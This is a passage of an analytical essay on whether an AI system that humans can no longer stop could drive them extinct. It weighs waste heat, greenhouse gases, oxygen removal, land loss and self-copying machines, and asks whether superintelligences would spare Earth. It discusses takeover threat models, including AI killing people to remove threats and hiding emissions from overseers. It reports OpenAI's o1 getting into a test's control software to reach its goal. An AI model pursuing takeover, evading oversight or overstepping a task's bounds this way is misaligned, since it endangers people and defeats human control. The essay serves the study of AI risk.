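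Readers who discussed *What if Alignment is Not Enough* mostly focused on its fifth step, the claim that no system could have enough control. Petillo supports this claim with two examples from physics. The pressure of a gas is easy to predict because the random movements of its molecules average out, but the paths of three bodies orbiting one another are hard to predict because tiny measurement errors grow exponentially. If a planet-wide machine economy is more like the three bodies, even a superintelligent system couldn't foresee the effects of its own activity.

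People often control things they can't predict. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. Oxygen levels and average temperatures are easy to measure, and on a planetary scale they usually change slowly. Supporters of the argument answer that machines would also alter countless subtler conditions, and that nobody can monitor them all. This is a reasonable worry about new chemical pollutants, but a pollutant would cause extinction only if it went unnoticed or uncorrected until it was too late to save anyone.

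One reader asked for the proof that control must fail. The person who replied didn't provide it and asked for patience, saying people needed to understand the general argument before they could follow the formal version. Another reader denied that small errors have to accumulate. They argued that people already run complicated machines with very low failure rates by adding backups and not pushing the equipment to its limits, and that a more intelligent system should be better at this. A supporter replied that backups work well in aircraft because the software isn't constantly changing, whereas a learning system keeps altering itself.

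*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case that an AI system could keep its goals from drifting. It suggests storing exact copies of the system's original goals in many places, with error correction to repair damaged data. Fresh copies of the original system could make the most important decisions. Systems doing routine work could regularly return to a tested state, and groups of them could vote on decisions. If each of three systems independently makes the wrong choice one time in 100, the majority will be wrong only about three times in 10,000. Voting doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, so the paper suggests giving the copies different information and backgrounds.

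Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that a powerful institution run by AI could, more likely than not, eliminate almost all internal drift. Their conclusion assumes that someone has worked out how to give AI systems the intended goals, which nobody has done yet. The same methods would preserve bad goals too. Still, if their conclusion is right, drift isn't inevitable, and a system that reliably kept the goal of protecting humans would have a reason to look for dangerous side effects.

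Such a system might also discover Landry and Ellen's argument for itself and, if it truly cared about people, could then shut itself down. A commenter compares the system to a villager who has been protecting his neighbours when a werewolf bites him, and who would kill himself if he learned that he would turn into a monster at the next full moon and kill everyone. Other critics suggest that the system could move its industry to another planet, or rebuild itself from biological materials that need the same conditions as humans.

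A supporter objected that the werewolf story assumes the system cares about people for long enough to act. If it decided that lasting alignment was impossible, it might abandon that goal for another. That could happen if the drift were quick, but Landry has estimated that selection might take up to 500 years to destroy the world's ecosystems, and a well-meaning system could do a lot in that time.

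Supporters have a better answer to the idea that machines might leave Earth. If only some left, the rest would have the planet's resources to themselves. Supporters also argue that a system made from biological materials would lose the standard, interchangeable parts that give machines their abilities. That is less convincing, because the system might accept being somewhat less capable in order to keep people alive.

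The seventh step also needs more support than it usually gets. Petillo points out that making silicon wafers involves temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person, but those conditions are confined to sealed equipment, and people live safely in the same cities. Machines can therefore need conditions that are lethal to humans without making the rest of the planet uninhabitable. The conflict with human needs becomes serious if machines take up most of the land or release enough heat and waste to change conditions everywhere.

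### The Great Oxidation Event

Living things have transformed the Earth's atmosphere before. Until about 2.4 billion years ago, the air contained almost no oxygen. Cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water, released oxygen as waste. For a long time, this oxygen reacted with iron in the oceans and with volcanic gases, but eventually it built up in the atmosphere. Geologists call this buildup the Great Oxidation Event.

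Oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. It may also have destroyed much of the methane that was keeping the planet warm, and so contributed to a severe ice age. Few fossils survive from that period, so scientists don't know how many species died out.

The episode shows that living things can transform the whole atmosphere without planning to or even being able to notice. The organisms harmed by the change couldn't stop it. It lasted because descendants of the cyanobacteria kept producing oxygen and other life came to depend on it.

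The analogy fails in several ways. Unlike cyanobacteria, an AI system could measure the air and choose to limit what it releases. Microbes also had time to adapt, because the change took many millions of years and they can reproduce in hours. Humans evolve far too slowly to adapt to new air within a few centuries, although they can build filters and shelters.

The older kinds of microbe didn't disappear either. Their descendants still live where oxygen doesn't reach, including deep mud and animals' intestines. Humans would have no such natural refuge if the whole atmosphere changed.

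### Whether anyone could keep the limits for good

Even a system that began by protecting humans would have to keep protecting them. Critch and Krueger mention two bodies of research, one suggesting that this is possible and the other suggesting that it is not.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These technologies are complex, so small faults can combine in unexpected ways. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one part quickly affects the next, so operators have little time to step in. Perrow thought extra safety devices could make things worse by adding complexity. Critch and Krueger infer that if AI turned the whole world into a system like this, people should expect catastrophic failures.

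Researchers who study high-reliability organizations are more optimistic. In these organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, people do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. Critch and Krueger conclude from this research that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without incident.

A few decades is short compared with the indefinite future. If the chance of a fatal failure is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting 100 years but only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000. A good record doesn't rule out a much higher risk, because even at 2% a year, humanity would have a 36% chance of getting through the first 50 years without a failure.

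The chance of never having a fatal failure is higher if the risk keeps falling. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, that chance is about 82%. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's methods might produce a decline like this, as long as the system learned from small failures before it had a large one.

High-reliability organizations depend on learning from mistakes and on being able to stop work when something looks wrong. A supporter of Landry and Ellen's argument points out that Boeing tightened its controls after two 737 Max crashes, yet one of its planes still lost a door in flight. This shows that careful organizations can miss things. But the plane landed safely, and American regulators grounded similar aircraft until inspectors had checked them. If a prepotent AI system made a comparable mistake with the atmosphere, people couldn't stop it, so the system would have to find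 and correct the mistake itself.

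## How machine industry could change the Earth's heat, air and land

An unstoppable AI system's industry could kill people by changing the planet only if it grew until its effects exceeded what people can tolerate. Researchers can use physics to calculate fairly reliably how large the industry would have to be. How soon it could reach that size depends on engineering and economics, and estimates vary enormously.

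### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. A furnace or a computer chip warms its surroundings directly, and friction turns most of a motor's useful work into heat too. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates what would happen to an Earth-like planet if its energy use kept growing.

Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Averaged over the Earth's surface, that is 0.04 watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases added by people trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much, so waste heat currently matters only in places like large, dense cities.

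The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. One percent of that is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, about 60 times humanity's present energy use. Energy use would reach this level after about six doublings, since 2⁶ = 64.

A planet that receives more heat warms up until it radiates the extra heat into space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, measured from absolute zero, so 1% more heat raises the temperature by about a quarter of 1%. The Earth radiates to space at an average of about 255 kelvin (−18°C), which gives a warming of

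255 × 0.01 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.6°C.

Balbi and Lingam's formula uses the surface temperature of 288 kelvin instead and gives 0.7°C. Both figures leave out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. A common estimate is that, with feedbacks included, each extra watt per square metre eventually warms the surface by about 0.8°C. One percent of absorbed sunlight is about 2.4 watts per square metre, so the planet would end up about 2°C warmer. That would do great damage, but humanity would survive.

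Balbi and Lingam consider two higher thresholds. In some ecological simulations, 6°C of rapid warming is enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. At about 42°C of warming, the upper atmosphere could become so moist that the planet loses much of its water. Balbi and Lingam also discuss an older proposal that 12°C would make large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. The table applies their formula to each level, starting from today's energy use.

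| Warming before feedbacks | Added heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use | Time at 2% growth a year | Time if energy use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7°C | 1% | 60 | 205 years | 6 years |
| 6°C | 9% | 500 | 315 years | 9 years |
| 12°C | 18% | 1,000 | 350 years | 10 years |
| 42°C | 72% | 4,200 | 420 years | 12 years |

Feedbacks would probably make warming reach 6°C and 12°C one or two doublings sooner. Balbi and Lingam tested their formula against a detailed climate simulation of industrial regions in 2100. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming, which is reasonably close to the simulation's 0.44 to 0.54°C but somewhat low.

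Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800. At that rate, people would have centuries to respond. Balbi and Lingam conclude that even 1% annual growth would make a planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth. If energy use doubled every year, the planet would become uninhabitable in little more than a decade.

Better efficiency would only delay the warming. If machines somehow released only a tenth as much heat for the same output, industry could double about 3.3 more times before reaching the same temperature. That would take about 115 years at 2% growth, but just over three years if industry doubled every year.

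The oceans would delay the warming, because deep water takes centuries to heat up. This would give people extra time if industry stopped growing, but if industry kept doubling every year, it could pass a dangerous level before the temperature had risen much.

### Where the energy comes from

Nuclear fission, nuclear fusion and burning fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so all of it adds heat to the Earth. Sunlight that mirrors or satellites send to the Earth also adds heat if it would otherwise have missed the planet.

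Most of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel would have warmed the ground anyway, so the panel adds heat only if it is darker than the surface it covers. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of sunlight and covers desert sand that reflects 30%. The area now absorbs an additional 20% of the sunlight. If the panel also converts 20% of the sunlight into electricity, it adds one unit of heat for each unit of electricity. A panel over dark forest might add almost no heat. A typical nuclear power station releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, including the heat from using the electricity.

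Solar power on Earth is therefore limited. If perfectly black panels covered the entire planet, the Earth would absorb about 43% more sunlight than it does now and warm by about 27°C, before counting climate feedbacks. An industry that needed more energy would have to bring it from space or release it from fuel.

Balbi and Lingam see three possible futures for a technological species: it keeps growing until it makes its planet unlivable, it stops growing, or it moves its most energy-intensive activities into space. It might also block sunlight with particles in the air or shades in orbit. Blocking 1% of sunlight to offset an equal amount of added heat seems feasible for an advanced industry, but blocking 72% would leave very little sunlight for crops.

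People would almost certainly notice an industry 500 times the size of today's. At 12°C of warming, some people might still live near the poles or in high mountains. At 42°C of warming, the Earth's average temperature would be about 57°C, and probably nobody could survive without artificial cooling. So on this path, humans would go extinct after about 10 to 12 doublings of today's energy use, or a little earlier if feedbacks were strong.

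### How fast automated industry could grow

AI's present energy use is tiny on this scale. Data centres, which also do much work unrelated to AI, used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 billion watts. Their consumption would have to grow about 22,000-fold to equal 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If it doubled every four years, it would reach that level in the early 2080s.

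Growth could be much faster if machines built more machines without human workers. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, describe three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers. Better workers might double output, better-run companies might triple it, and office workers who move into manual jobs might double it again, for a total gain of about tenfold.
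2. Robots replace human workers, and automated factories build more robots and more factories.
3. Very small machines build things from atoms or molecules, and copy themselves much faster than large machines can.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double in about a year at first, though elsewhere in the note they say "a few years". One of their calculations starts from the value American manufacturers add each year, which is about half what their buildings and equipment are worth. If all that value went into more factories, the stock would double in about two years. They shorten this to about a year because AI systems would run the factories better.

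Their other calculation estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that works day and night, and does each job twice as well as an average worker, could earn about $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to build, it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories would lengthen this time and cheap AI labour would shorten it, and after allowing for both they again estimate about a year. Both calculations assume that AI systems can already do all the work, and neither is based on observing machines reproduce.

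Growth should then speed up with experience. In many industries, costs fall by half after production has doubled a few times. If the cost of making robots halved after every three doublings, the time needed to double their number would halve too. If the first doubling took a year, six doublings would take 4.5 years and 12 would take about 5.6. Based on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply, Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling, and the limits natural resources might set, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

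Animal growth is a weak guide to industrial growth. A rat grows from food that other living things have made, while a machine economy has to mine its ore, refine it and build the refineries. Humanoid robots would also start from a very low number. Davidson and Hadshar put the total ever made at under 100,000, so it would take about 15 doublings to match the number of human workers in the world.

The researcher Damon Binder (2026) gives a more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, where he argues that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he bases this on American government figures for what each of 398 sectors buys from the others. He adds how much equipment each sector needs and how quickly it wears out, then calculates the fastest the economy could grow if it put all its output into growth.

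Suppose an economy has machines worth $100 and can produce $100 of new ones a year after replacing those that wear out. It doubles in a year if every new machine goes to work making more machines, but grows more slowly if people take part of the output as houses, cars and holidays. Binder's figure is therefore an upper limit, and an economy that gave people almost nothing would come closest to it.

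Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers further changes, such as cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. With these included, his central estimate for the maximum growth rate is one doubling every four to eight months. He calls these changes a grab bag of effects, each with its own uncertainties.

Several things could keep real growth well below these ceilings:

- **Machinery.** Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and raw metal to switch to maximum growth at once, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. It would first have to build the industries that supply the others.
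- **Energy.** Binder finds in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Power stations and the equipment that supplies them take longest to produce enough to replace themselves.
- **Materials.** Davidson and Hadshar expect substitution and better mining to overcome shortages, as they have before. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy.
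- **Robots.** No existing robots can do all the work in the chain from mine to finished machine, so growth of this kind can't begin yet.

Most economists expect AI to raise growth by a few percentage points at best. They are extrapolating from earlier technologies, which still needed human workers, so their forecasts aren't direct evidence about an economy that doesn't need them. But Binder's calculation isn't a forecast. The person who reposted an interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is.

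The extinction argument doesn't depend on yearly doubling. If people had permanently lost the ability to stop the machines, industry that doubled every ten years would still grow enough to cause 12°C of warming in about a century. Speed matters more before people lose that ability, because it determines how long they have to notice the growth and halt it.

Davidson and Hadshar think energy will eventually limit the number of robots. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, about 10¹⁶ watts, could run 100 trillion humanoid robots as efficient as human bodies. They note that producing far more energy than the Earth receives from the Sun would make the planet uninhabitable. But even 10¹⁶ watts would do serious damage if it came from fusion, because the added heat would warm the Earth by nearly 6°C before feedbacks.

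### Very small machines that copy themselves

Waste heat would also limit the fastest kind of growth anyone has proposed. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) examines hypothetical microscopic robots that copy themselves using carbon and energy from living things. People often call this the "gray goo" problem.

A robot that copied itself every 100 seconds could theoretically have enough descendants to convert all living matter in about two hours, if they were already spread evenly around the world and nothing slowed them down. But Freitas estimated that building each kilogram of robots would release about 100 megajoules of heat. Roughly half the conversion would happen in the last doubling, so the robots would have to slow down to avoid cooking their food. He calculated how long that last doubling must take to keep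 the Earth below a given temperature:

| Average surface temperature | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months |
| 27°C | 4 months |
| 47°C | 46 days |
| 100°C | 12 days |

Freitas's simplified Earth starts at 8°C, colder than the real one, because the model leaves out the greenhouse effect. The first row therefore represents about 4°C of warming. The robots would also have to work above a minimum speed, because living things grow back. Freitas estimated this minimum at between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter removed each year.

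The designs he examined need much more sulphur than living things contain. Collecting it could slow the robots further, making copying take up to 41 times as long. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out that real replicators would also wear out or suffer damage.

Nobody has built such robots, and Freitas thought they were highly unlikely to arise by accident. He found the heat reassuring because authorities could detect it early and send in defensive machines. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* likewise concludes that defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop. This is a good reason to prepare, but if people had already lost control of everything capable of fighting the robots, they would have perhaps 20 months of warning and no means of defence. If the robots finished, they would have destroyed all food on land, and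 human extinction would be very likely.

### Greenhouse gases

Machines could warm the planet with far less energy if they released gases that trap heat. Michael Vermeer, who assessed ways to stop a rogue AI worldwide, also led a 2025 RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried. His team set out to disprove its own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. He explains the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

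The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and the team concluded that using all of them probably wouldn't kill everyone. They considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but an AI would have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

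Vermeer's team also concluded that ordinary global warming would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team concluded that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave humans nowhere to live.

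This amount may be too low to cause extinction. Tonne for tonne, the most powerful of these gases trap more than 20,000 times as much heat as carbon dioxide over a century. By a rough calculation, 300 million tonnes would add about 6 to 7 watts per square metre and eventually warm the planet by about 5°C. That would be a disaster, but people could probably still live in the coldest regions. Extinction would require either considerably more gas or feedbacks that became much stronger as the planet warmed.

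Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. The Sociable accordingly calls the climate scenario "malicious geoengineering". Vermeer lists four things the AI would need: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to carry on without people.

If he is right about accidents, the study counts against the five-premise argument, in which the deaths are a by-product. But he was considering an AI that takes over roughly the industry we have now. Factories currently release somewhat less than 30,000 tonnes of the longest-lived greenhouse gases a year, partly as a by-product of making aluminium. Releasing 300 million tonnes would take over 10,000 years at that rate, but only 13 or 14 years if emissions doubled every year. An unstoppable, carelessly run industry could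 therefore release that much by accident, although its waste heat might well make the planet unlivable first.

A release would be hard to hide because scientists measure these gases in parts per trillion. In 2018 they reported that someone was still making a banned CFC, at a rate of about 13,000 tonnes a year. A release of 300 million tonnes would be more than 20,000 times that yearly amount. But scientists took several years to notice the CFC, and longer to trace most of it to eastern China. A fast release could be over before anyone identified the source, and the gas would stay in the air for centuries unless someone found a way to remove it.

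An AI needs a secret plan only while people can still interfere. A commenter on Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that after a permanent loss of control, the AI could take as long as it liked. In that case, it would no longer need to meet two of Vermeer's four requirements, aiming for extinction and persuading humans to help. It would still need to control physical industry and be able to run it without people.

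### Removing the oxygen

In Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report from September 2026, Stuart Russell gives removing oxygen from the atmosphere as an example of a lethal action a future AI might take. He stresses that current systems don't pose this kind of danger.

The atmosphere contains about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of oxygen. Burning fossil fuels uses roughly 3.7 × 10¹³ kilograms a year. At that rate, it would take about 15,000 years to consume half the oxygen, and people could still live near sea level after that.

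The fuel would run out long before the oxygen did. Freitas estimated that all the world's coal, including undiscovered deposits, contains 1 to 2 × 10¹⁶ kilograms of carbon. Burning all that coal would use up only 2% to 5% of the oxygen. Burning a mass of sugar equal to the mass of all living things would use 0.5%. The carbon dioxide from the coal would do far more harm than the loss of oxygen, because it would heat the planet severely.

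Machines could also crush rock so that the iron in it reacts with oxygen in the air, much as iron rusts. Removing half the oxygen this way would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of basalt, a common volcanic rock. That is around 500,000 times the mass of all the materials people extract in a year. An industry that doubled every year would need about 19 years to process that much rock, and would probably have overheated the planet by then.

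Russell argues more broadly that people may not be able to imagine the method. He compares this to asking chimpanzees how humans could wipe them out. This is a fair warning against treating any list of dangers as complete. But any method of removing oxygen from the air has to put an enormous mass of it somewhere, and scientists already measure changes of a few parts per million, so people would very probably notice years before the air became dangerous. If an AI did remove most of the oxygen, nearly everyone would die, and any survivors would depend permanently on sealed shelters and machines that make oxygen.

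### Land and food

People could lose the land they need to grow food long before machines overheated the planet. A solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre of ground on average, including the gaps between panels. Solar farms would have to cover about 2 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mexico, to supply as much energy as humanity uses now.

After three doublings, they would need about 16 million square kilometres, as much land as all the world's crops occupy. After six, they would need about 130 million, which is all the land that isn't under ice. A solar-powered industry would therefore run out of land at about the size where a fusion-powered one would have warmed the planet by 2°C.

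Machines could build solar panels in deserts or at sea before using farmland. Panels in the Sahara alone could supply more than four times humanity's present energy use, and the oceans cover more than twice the area of the land. Better panels would need less space. But farmland is flat, accessible and often close to roads and power lines, so it may be cheaper to build on than a remote desert or the open sea. Where the machines built first would depend on cost and on whether anything protected the farms.

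Davidson and Hadshar's 100 trillion robots would need far more space. Even with today's solar panels packed edge to edge, supplying the robots' 10¹⁶ watts would take about half the Earth's surface, which is more than all its land.

Mining would compete for land too. People extract about 100 billion tonnes of material a year. If an industry 60 times as large used materials as today's does, it would remove the equivalent of about 1.5 centimetres from the whole land surface every year. In practice it would dig much deeper in fewer places, but it would also need space for waste rock, factories and roads.

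People could grow food without farmland by using electric light. Plants turn only a few percent of the electricity into edible energy, so feeding everyone this way would take one to two times as much energy as humanity uses today. That is impossible now, but it would take about 3% of the energy output of an industry 60 times as large as today's. People would still have to persuade or compel the AI systems that controlled this energy to provide it.

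Everyone would notice the loss of farmland, and food prices would rise well before the last fields disappeared. Stored food would last only months, so billions could starve within a year or two of a worldwide collapse in farming, as they do in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario. But *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone across all the environments where people live, and left any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Small groups could still fish, or farm land the machines had no use for.

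These survivors would be safe only if the industry stopped growing. If it kept doubling after covering the useful land, it would need energy from fusion or sunlight collected in space, all of which would add heat to the Earth. Another four to six doublings would heat the Earth so much that even the poles and mountains might no longer support people.

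## Whether the systems would leave humans room to live

An industry that kept doubling would eventually overheat the Earth, but the AI systems running it might stop expanding, move into space or set aside somewhere for people to live. Someone can accept that people might permanently lose control of AI and still doubt that everyone would die. The usual reasons are that the systems would give up very little by sparing the Earth, that they would gain by trading with humans, and that training would leave them with at least a slight concern for people. Some people also expect a few humans to survive in shelters or remote places whatever the systems did.

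### The price of the Earth

The Earth intercepts less than one part in a billion of the Sun's light. A very advanced industry might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would freeze the Earth unless the builders left a gap for sunlight to reach it. Supporters of rapid AI development often argue that a superintelligence would leave humans alone, because the rest of the solar system holds far more matter and energy than the Earth does.

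*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) compares the Earth's share of sunlight to $77 out of the $170 billion that the French businessman Bernard Arnault then had. Arnault wouldn't miss $77, but he won't give it to a stranger for that reason alone. By the same reasoning, an AI system wouldn't leave humans their sunlight just because it could easily do without it. It would also need a reason to spare them.

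If a superintelligence did want people to live, Yudkowsky adds, keeping them alive would take only a small part of the solar system's energy. A human body uses about 100 watts, so all of humanity uses about 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Growing their food under electric lights would take far more power, but still a trivial amount for an industry that could collect the Sun's whole output.

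A superintelligence might also be content with very little. Yudkowsky doubts that this would help, because a company whose AI left for the woods with one solar panel would consider that a failure and build another AI. He also cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a computer and retrieve a piece of text. The target computer had failed to start because of a fault in the test, so o1 got into the software that ran the test, started a new copy of the target and made it print the text.

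The o1 example shows persistence at an assigned task, which isn't the same as wanting unlimited energy. Yudkowsky's argument about commercial incentives is stronger, because customers pay for systems that keep working on hard problems. A single system that kept expanding could also use up the resources left by systems satisfied with less, unless they stopped it.

### Threat, haste and indifference

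An AI might kill people to remove a threat. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had built one superintelligence could build another. The first could prevent this by watching everyone constantly, but he thinks killing them would be easier than leaving "clever antagonists at your rear".

Christiano, replying to the post, agreed that a fairly weak AI might have to kill people to be sure of winning, but argued that a very powerful one could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion. Another commenter added that it could assign several superintelligent guards to each person using few resources compared with those needed to feed that person. An AI is therefore most likely to kill people because of the threat they pose during a takeover or soon afterwards, and that threat matters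 less as the AI grows stronger.

An AI rushing to expand could kill people even after they had stopped being a threat to it. Nearly all the resources it could ever use are in space, but the industry needed to reach them has to start on Earth. Christiano thinks the environmental damage from this early growth is a much more likely cause of death than a Dyson sphere. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow the growth by closer to a month than a year. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, similarly estimates that keeping people alive would require a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year.

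A month's delay could be trivial or disastrous for an AI. Stars shine for billions of years, and the expansion of the universe takes about as long to carry distant galaxies out of reach. A month is less than a hundred-billionth of ten billion years, so a patient AI with no rivals would lose almost nothing by waiting. Greenblatt estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach.

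Suppose two rival AIs have equal industries that double every month. If one pauses for a month to protect the atmosphere, the other becomes twice as large and might then take everything. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, the winner would have less reason to hurry, and people's survival would depend more on whether it cared about them.

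An AI might also be in a hurry because it values the near future much more than the distant future. Greenblatt notes that such an AI would be less likely to attempt a takeover, since much of what it wanted would have lost its value by the time it won. It would also be more willing to make a deal with people.

Soares points out that living things contain energy, so an indifferent AI could have a reason to destroy them even if it faced no threat or rival. He estimated, from memory and without rechecking the calculation, that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight there. That is a small gain, and an AI could collect it only once. But it could burn the forests and mine the asteroids too, so having the asteroids wouldn't give it a reason to leave the forests alone.

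Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. This doesn't contradict Soares, because an AI that cared nothing for people would take even a tiny gain. Soares wrote his post only to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do, and accepted that he needed another argument to show that AIs would be indifferent.

### Trade and the missing wage

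Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Economists call this the law of comparative advantage, and some people infer from it that AI systems would always find humans worth keeping. Suppose a machine and a person can each spend a day either inspecting chips or repairing cables:

| | Chips inspected in a day | Cables repaired in a day |
|---|---|---|
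| Machine | 1,000 | 500 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

For each cable it repairs, the machine gives up two inspections, while the person gives up only half an inspection. If the person repairs two cables and the machine inspects one chip in return for each, the person ends the day with two inspected chips instead of one, and the machine gives up two inspections instead of four to have its cables repaired. Both gain, although the machine is far better at both jobs.

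Now suppose the machine uses 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. It could repair the two cables itself in 0.4% of a day, using 0.04 kilowatt-hours, so it wouldn't give the person more than that for the work. The person needs about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day, 60 times as much. Trading leaves the person better off than working alone, but they would still starve.

The law of comparative advantage assumes that both traders will go on existing whatever they earn. *On comparative advantage and AGI* says that "comparative advantage alone doesn't mean you get to eat". Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could still do useful work after people had cars, but whose work wasn't always worth enough to pay for their hay.

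The law also doesn't show that trade is more profitable than theft. If the person owns 1,000 square metres of land, solar panels there could produce about 240 kilowatt-hours a day, or 6,000 times the most that the machine would give for their labour. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that nobody has to pay people whom they can force to work, or whose resources they can take. Yudkowsky notes that European settlers could gain more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them. According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an AI will trade with people if guarantees already protect their property, but trade doesn't provide those guarantees.

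Economists optimistic about wages mostly assume that people remain in charge. Maxwell Tabarrok, in *AGI will not make labor worthless*, argues that humans will own the AIs and spend some of the proceeds on things that other humans make. He concedes that his case is "not a mathematical deduction". In *What About The Horses?* (2025), he responds to readers who asked why humans wouldn't be replaced as horses were. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* expects people to specialise in work that calls for judgement while computers take on cheaper tasks, but acknowledges that the law of comparative advantage doesn't determine how people and computers divide the gains. The economist Noah Smith, whom *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* criticises, accepts that people could lose their jobs if they had to compete with AIs for something scarce, such as energy. An expanding machine industry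 would compete with people for such resources.

Some writers want the law to provide the missing guarantees. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans and AIs are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side did, each would do better by disabling or destroying it, though both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue over harm done to them. Each side would then expect a long series of profitable deals, which it would lose by attacking.

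Salib and Goldstein's plan to give AIs property rights could prevent a conflict as long as humans and AIs each had something to offer the other. Guive Assadi, who also supports property rights for AIs, pointed out on the podcast AXRP (episode 48, 2026) that the plan assumes AIs will still want to employ humans, for instance to maintain data centres.

Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that property could protect people even after their work became worthless. Owners are secure partly because everyone expects everyone else to respect property. If AIs took what humans owned, each AI would have reason to fear losing its own property next. AIs might therefore leave human property alone to keep their own secure.

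Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a companion page to their book, that people never respected the property of dodos and until fairly recently often ignored the property rights of people from other cultures. European countries seized land overseas for centuries while property at home stayed fairly secure. AIs might similarly exclude humans from their property rules without weakening those rules among themselves. Assadi's argument holds only if AIs would regard taking human property as a dangerous precedent, and it isn't clear why they would if humans were obviously different and too weak to retaliate.

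### Caring a little

AI systems that cared even slightly about people might save them if doing so took almost none of the systems' resources. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more on protecting the environment, helping people they hardly care about, and honouring gods they doubt exist.

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, a 2024 collection, reprints Christiano's longer case. He thinks humans, the only highly intelligent species we know of, would devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. Humans evolved that kindness without anyone aiming for it, whereas developers train AI to imitate people and to treat them well. Christiano thinks AIs might care less than humans do, but he sees no basis for putting the chance of slight kindness near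 zero.

He found one opposing argument plausible. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. Further training might remove any kindness that hindered the AI. Christiano replied that this would happen only if kindness were a disadvantage during training.

Soares doubted that humans are kind in the required sense. He thought that people who met a young alien civilization would be more likely to teach it the meaning of friendship than to give it whatever it currently wanted. An AI with its own version of this impulse might try to improve humans in ways they would hate.

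Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI with a few humanlike preferences wouldn't simply have human values with a low weight. They list ways in which an AI could care about giving people what they want and still ruin them:

- It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction.
- It might enforce the values of the 2020s forever.
- It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.
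- It might convert everyone into digital minds and leave them in a simulation, where the first to master it would become permanent dictators.

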